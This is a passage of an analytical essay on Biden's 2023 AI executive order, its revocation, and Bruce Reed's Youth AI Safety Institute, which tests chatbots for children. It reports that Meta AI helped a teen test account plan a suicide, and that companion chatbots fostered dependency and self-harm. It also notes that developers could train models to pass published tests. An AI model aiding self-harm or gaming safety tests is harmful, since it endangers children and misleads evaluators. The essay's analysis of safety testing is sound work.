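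In July the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that the 270-day actions were complete and on time. The last full count, published on the order's first anniversary in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), was more than one hundred actions, all on schedule. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) lists some of the final deliveries, including the attorney general's report, the hiring guidance for contractors, a program to record clinical errors caused by AI, and a strategy for regulating AI in drug development.

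The agencies reported which tasks they had completed, and the White House, which wanted the order to look like a success, added up the results. There is no particular reason to doubt the total, since many of the products are public documents. But it gives equal weight to very unequal tasks. The State Department could complete one by considering whether to begin writing a regulation. Commerce completed another by proposing the rule on foreign cloud customers, which would bind nobody until it became final and was still not final when Biden left office. Completing every task is good evidence that Reed's council kept the agencies moving, but weak evidence that AI became any safer.

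### Objections to the order

Critics said the reporting duty stretched the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the country could produce what its military needed. They argued that a chatbot's test results had little in common with steel and ammunition, and that Biden was using an emergency law to start regulating an industry that Congress had not yet decided to regulate. The drafters anticipated this objection and justified the reports as a way to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense.

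A better reply is that the act also lets the government collect information from industry, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey suppliers that matter to the military. Asking a developer what it is training and how it protects the model weights resembles these surveys. A question about whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon seems closer to safety regulation, though the answer would certainly be useful for defense too. No court had ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order.

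Critics also made a more technical objection to the thresholds, arguing that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. A small model trained on well-chosen data may be more dangerous in one field than a huge general one. A company could also stay under the cluster threshold by splitting its machines between two sites, although it would still have to report a model that passed 10^26 operations.

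All of this is true, and the drafters seem to have known it, because they set the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. They needed a criterion that companies could measure before training began, which is possible for computing power but not for danger. The threshold is defensible as a rough rule for deciding which companies to ask for information. It would be a bad rule for deciding which models are safe, but the order did not use it for that. The more serious weakness was that the thresholds needed regular revision. The order told Commerce to revise them, but Commerce had not replaced them with final conditions by the time the administration ended.

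Cruz charged in his letter that the order would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies". He mainly cited personal and financial connections. Matheny sat on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic, and RAND had received $16 million for AI work from Open Philanthropy, which Cruz wrongly called the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, as the Washington Examiner explains. But Moskovitz had also been a major early investor in Anthropic, so Cruz's concern about a conflict of interest had some basis. Buchanan, whose former research center at Georgetown was funded almost entirely by the foundation's grants, told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

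The text is a better guide to whom the order favors than the connections are, and it does not obviously favor large firms. The reporting duty fell on companies that could pay for a very expensive training run, and start-ups were exempt because they were small. Another section directed agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, data and cloud computing against competitors. Cruz's claim that officials could monitor every company even considering an AI model overlooks the thresholds. The remaining objection is that once a reporting system exists, a later administration could lower the thresholds or turn reports into licenses, and large companies would cope with that best.

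Civil rights advocates had the opposite complaint, that the order did too little to restrict the police and border authorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official who had helped write the administration's AI principles, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement was one of the government's biggest challenges with AI, and mentioned facial recognition and drones, including at the border. Facial recognition is less accurate for some racial groups than others and has contributed to mistaken arrests.

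The order banned none of this. It directed the attorney general to write a report recommending safeguards and identifying where AI could make policing more efficient. It also instructed agencies to prevent discrimination in public benefits, but exempted their civil and criminal enforcement work from that instruction. Its immigration passages covered visas for skilled workers, not surveillance.

The administration's answer was the OMB guidance, which required minimum safeguards for several police and immigration uses of AI. The guidance did constrain federal agencies, but the critics were largely right on this point. A chief AI officer could waive the safeguards in particular cases, and they did not cover national security systems or bind state and local police, who make most of the arrests in the United States.

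### Whether it was heavy-handed

In the Sidecar interview, Reed described the order as only a code of best practices and said it "was never a heavy handed regulation". He also called the voluntary commitments the most important things in it.

The reporting duty does not fit that description. A company can ignore a code of best practices, but willfully refusing to provide information under the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. On the day Reed convened his council in January 2024, the White House itself announced that agencies had used the act "to compel" developers to report, and that companies "now must share this information". The order also gave the national security adviser and the budget director 240 days to coordinate steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory, once the Department of Homeland Security had built those guidelines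 into its advice for critical infrastructure.

Reed has the better argument on whether the order was "heavy-handed." The duty covered a handful of very rich companies, which mostly had to report facts they already had. They needed no license and could release a model regardless of its test results. Reed's account would have been accurate if he had called the order a code of best practices with one compulsory part, which was the part Cruz found most alarming.

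## The order's revocation and Reed's work at Common Sense Media

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He revoked it together with 77 other Biden-era orders and actions, and gave no separate reason for it. The stated aim of the revocations, quoted in Tech.co's *Trump Reverses Biden's AI Safety Law*, was to "restore common sense to the Federal Government". In their 2024 platform, Republicans had called the AI order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

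Some investors shared that hostility. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described a meeting with Biden officials about AI as "absolutely horrifying" and said it helped persuade him to support Trump. Reed, who had attended meetings with Andreessen, disputed such accounts in the 2025 Mashable interview that Creative Collaboration reposted. He thought the investors' main grievance was the Securities and Exchange Commission's pursuit of cryptocurrency companies, some of which Andreessen had backed. That explanation is convenient for Reed because it leaves out his own work on AI, and Andreessen could have objected to both the AI policy and the cryptocurrency enforcement.

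The replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 23 January. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. Eric Gastfriend, who directs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, according to MacKenzie's *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*.

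### What survived

The law firm Mintz (2025) considered the repeal partly symbolic because agencies had already produced or set up more than 60 of the reports, guidance documents and councils that Biden had ordered. Most of the work that survived was already finished or had never depended on the order's authority.

The revocation immediately ended compulsory reporting by developers of the most powerful models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes this requirement as a key provision that was still in effect until that day. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule, so no reporting requirement remained after the revocation.

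Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. A year later, the center was holding technical meetings in Washington about advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

The rules for federal use of AI survived in altered form. Fortune (2025) reported fears that Trump would erase Biden's limits on government use of discriminatory AI tools. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the 2024 guidance but kept the chief AI officers. Agencies must still test high-impact systems before using them, keep a human in charge and offer people a way to appeal. The new guidance dropped the explicit duty to look for and reduce discrimination.

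The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued. The companies had signed them voluntarily in August 2024, and both reported in September 2025 that the renamed center was still looking for security flaws in their systems.

NIST's technical guidance also remained available, as the advocacy group ARI had predicted that week. In its July 2025 action plan, the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework for managing AI risk.

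### Government review returns

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, while it was fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon contract. Officials began planning a new directive on AI and cybersecurity soon afterward.

Reed welcomed the change. In May he told Hendrix that the administration now recognized the "enormous national security" challenges that such models pose. He thought it good for the national government to be "on the lookout", since he considered AI the most powerful technology ever invented. In an article published the same day, Reed recalled that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed AI safety as "hand-wringing" a year earlier.

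The praise, on 21 May, was slightly premature. Trump was due to sign the directive in the Oval Office that day, in front of technology executives, but called the event off because he disliked the text. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June, as Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports. This version set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. "Trusted partners" would also get early access, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

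The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) liked that the framework was voluntary but feared that so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, under a different power, when Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models. It restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Axios reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, so the episode is not clear evidence of retaliation. Axios also concluded that the controls had in effect created a licensing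 regime that could eventually extend to other companies.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Export controls, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| What the government gets | Reports on training plans, security and the company's own tests | Access to the model for up to a month before release | Control over foreign access |
| Models covered | Set mainly by computing power | Chosen in a process led by the NSA director | Anthropic's most advanced |
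| Power over release | None | None, if the company declines to take part | Enough to take models off the market |

Trump's order formally demands less than Biden's did, but a company deciding whether to volunteer in late 2026 knows what happened to Anthropic. The 2023 system was also more predictable, because developers could tell from their own training plans whether they had to report. In early November 2026, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

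The export controls also weaken Reed's claim that the Biden administration lacked the authority to overreach. Commerce's export powers rest on a 2018 law that was also available to Biden's officials. In January 2025 they used those powers to issue a rule restricting the export of the most advanced closed models' weights. They never used such controls to force a model off the American market, and it is uncertain whether a court would have allowed it. But Reed would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the administration chose restraint.

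### The Youth AI Safety Institute

At Common Sense Media, Reed narrowed his focus from AI in general to its effects on children. His main concern was AI companions. In May 2026, he wrote that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had used one and that too many of the conversations had led to emotional dependency, self-harm or suicide. Several families have sued AI companies over their children's deaths. Reed told Hendrix that if the point of AI is to be as smart as humans or smarter, companies should be able to stop it from encouraging children to kill themselves.

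He also wrote that a third of teenagers would "just as soon talk to an AI companion as to a human". Common Sense's own summary is that nearly a third find conversations with AI at least as satisfying as talking with real-life friends. This is a more modest claim, because a teenager can enjoy both equally and still want the friends.

The group launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026, with a budget of $20 million a year, to test AI products that children use, publish the results and set safety standards. Hendrix describes Reed as its leader, but the launch announcement from Common Sense Media (2026) doesn't mention him. It says the Institute was looking for its first executive director and that Robbie Torney, the group's head of AI assessments, led the standards and evaluations. Reed has explained and defended the Institute in public, but the credit or blame for particular ratings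 belongs mostly to Torney's team.

The testers pose as young users and hold long conversations with a product, some ordinary and some meant to provoke a failure. They then rate its risk on a scale from minimal to unacceptable. Geoffrey Fowler, a former newspaper columnist who works for the Institute, writes in *What is AI doing to our kids?* about a test from before the launch in which Meta AI, the chatbot built into Instagram, helped one of Torney's teen test accounts plan a suicide.

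People still do this work by hand. The Youth AI Safety Institute plans to turn it into repeatable automated tests. According to the launch announcement, developers will be able to run open-source versions on their own models. Fowler's eventual goal is regular testing of dozens of popular products, and of the underlying models before and after release.

Common Sense had been rating AI products since 2023, so the Institute inherited several of its best-known ratings. Common Sense rated Grok, xAI's chatbot, an unacceptable risk in January 2026 and Claude a moderate one in March. It rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk". On 14 July, in its first major rating after the launch, the Institute rated the AI features in Google Search unacceptable. It found them too unsafe and unreliable to be children's default source of answers, and users can't avoid them.

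The Youth AI Safety Institute has also published surveys. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds. The most popular chatbots, however, officially require users to be at least 13. This suggests that ratings of how a product treats teenagers will miss many of the children who use it.

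### Crash tests, pajamas and hairdryers

Reed argues for the Institute by citing three older products. He credits the crash-test ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a body funded by car insurers, with pushing automakers to build safer cars. He writes that deaths from children's clothing catching fire fell from one a week to two a year within a decade of federal testing of pajamas. After Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, toughened its standard for hairdryers in the early 1990s, electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to a total of one over seven years.

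The numbers are impressive, but they support different policies. Only the car ratings work the way the Institute does, by informing buyers and embarrassing manufacturers. Reed says the ratings go back half a century, but Duffy, in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, dates independent crash testing to the mid-1990s. Reed describes the Institute's work as "evaluation, not regulation", but his two most dramatic examples, pajamas and hairdryers, depended on more than evaluation. The pajama standard was federal law, so companies could not legally sell pajamas that failed it. The hairdryer standard called for a device that cuts the current when the dryer falls into water, and retailers had good reason to insist on it.

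Reed doesn't mention that manufacturers met the pajama standard partly by treating fabric with Tris, a flame retardant that the government banned from children's clothing in 1977 because of evidence that it could cause cancer. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake by training its product to end any conversation about distress. The chatbot would do well on a test for harmful advice but could leave an unhappy child with nobody to talk to.

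Duffy notes that AI models often change weekly or monthly, while a car changes little after it goes on sale. After an update, a rating may describe a product that no longer exists. The Institute's homepage still showed the January rating of Grok after the Google review came out in July.

Chatbots also answer differently each time. Two cars of the same model are nearly identical, so testers can learn a lot about the rest by wrecking a few. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. Testers who held 300 such conversations would have about a 74 percent chance (0.999^300) of seeing no dangerous answers. They would need roughly 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and they would have to start again after each significant update. If the public held a million such conversations a day, the chatbot would give about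 1,000 dangerous answers in that time.

Testers who deliberately provoke failures will find them sooner, but the failure rate in such a test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Automation is the only realistic way to run enough trials, so the Institute's planned tests matter more than its present ones. If a test is published, however, a developer can train a model to pass it. Similarly, after the Insurance Institute introduced a tougher frontal test in 2012 that struck only the driver's side, some carmakers strengthened that side and neglected the passenger's.

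When Hendrix raised the technical problem, Reed agreed that it was big but said that setting standards was harder. Standards for AI are harder to agree on than a rule that pajamas shouldn't burn, because parents disagree about what a 13-year-old should be able to discuss with a machine. In *What we've learned from three years of testing AI* (2026), Hadley Dixon, who assesses AI risk for the Institute, wrote after nearly three years of testing that she had found no broadly accepted definition of safe AI and that every company still "sets its own safety bar".

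The analogy works best for gross failures, such as a chatbot helping a teenager plan a suicide, because a single example is damning and a company can fix the problem without settling any argument about values. It works less well for emotional dependence or lost learning, which develop over months and cannot be measured by a test of a few conversations. Reed told Hendrix that the effect on learning would take a long time to understand. No one yet has a count of injuries from chatbots comparable to the death counts behind his three examples, so it will be difficult to show that the ratings saved anyone.

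### Money from the companies it rates

Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, alongside several philanthropies and wealthy donors. The Institute acknowledges in *We're crash-testing AI* that "some of our funders make AI products that we test." It says it has full control over its standards and results, and its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees of funders from its advisory board.

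Hendrix asked Reed about this, and Reed replied that Common Sense had spent 20 years earning its independence, that its money came from a mix of sources, and that the companies had no say in the tests or in what the Institute publishes. "We get yelled at all the time by the companies whose products we rate," he said. He added that it would be great if government did the testing, but that the current government was not inclined to do it.

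The published ratings give him some support, since a "high risk" label for ChatGPT doesn't help OpenAI. But Anthropic has a milder rating than its main competitors, and the worst ratings went to Google and xAI, which are not on the list of funders. Claude may simply be safer for teenagers, but because Common Sense Media accepted the money, outsiders can't tell from the ratings alone whether that explains the difference. Even if funding doesn't change a rating, it could affect which products the testers examine first or how long they wait before publishing bad news.

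The crash-test comparison doesn't help Reed here, because the car insurers who pay for the tests lose money when people are hurt and so want the tests to be strict. Underwriters Laboratories is a better precedent, because manufacturers pay it to certify their products and it has kept its reputation for more than a century. The Institute could strengthen Reed's answer by publishing how much each company gives, which isn't in its list of funders.

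### The deal with OpenAI and the case for state laws

OpenAI was also a political ally of Common Sense by then. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill backed by Common Sense that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors, saying it was broad enough to amount to a ban. Common Sense turned to a ballot initiative, and OpenAI filed a competing one. On 9 January 2026 the two organizations announced that they had merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

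According to Common Sense Media's (2026) summary, the measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, and stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with minors. It would also ban advertising targeted at children and require independent safety audits. The results would go to the state attorney general, who could investigate companies and seek penalties. These terms are far stronger than the single mention of protecting children in the 2023 voluntary commitments.

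The deal gave Common Sense a powerful supporter, but there are still good objections to it. Common Sense gave up some of its leverage, and a company that the law would regulate helped decide which version voters might see. The summary lists enforcement by the attorney general but no right for families to sue, although parents' lawsuits had done much to expose the dangers of AI companions. OpenAI also had its own initiative, unlike the companies that bargained over California's privacy law in 2018, and Steyer cited the risk of confusing voters as a reason to join forces.

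The January announcement left open whether the legislature or voters in November would set the rules. By May Reed was talking about the legislature. He told Hendrix that there was a good chance of passing "strong chatbot guardrails" in California that year. In June he appeared in Paris with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whom he has known since about 1992. In OpenAI's *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026), he argued that AI companies don't need to hook the young as tobacco companies did, and that making products as "sticky" as possible for children would be bad for both the children and business.

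Reed would prefer national laws but doesn't think states should wait for them. He told Hendrix that Washington was "largely absent", while governors and attorneys general of both parties were acting. He praised new laws in California and New York that require developers of frontier models to be more open about safety, and a California law that makes devices and app stores pass on a signal of the user's age. He argued that a strong California law can become the national standard, as the state's privacy law had.

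That argument works better for disclosure laws, because everyone in the country can read a safety report that one state requires a company to publish. If a state restricts what a chatbot may say to minors, the company can apply the rule only in that state and leave the product unchanged for children elsewhere. Whether it does so depends on the cost of running two versions and on how bad it would look.

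In 2025 Reed named explicit deepfakes as an issue on which the parties and the industry might agree. Within weeks Congress passed a law, backed by Melania Trump, against publishing them without the subject's consent. In May 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill on AI companions and minors.

The larger federal threat to Reed's strategy is preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which Steyer called "an outrageous betrayal of the states" in Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order, "Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). The order says it exempts child safety laws, but the advocacy group Fairplay doubted that the exemption would hold in *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children at Risk* (2025). The order can't repeal state laws, which stay in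 force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *Practical Impact of President Trump's New Executive Order Curbing State AI Laws*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Steyer answered in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) that Congress should act on AI but leave states free to pass and enforce their own safety laws.
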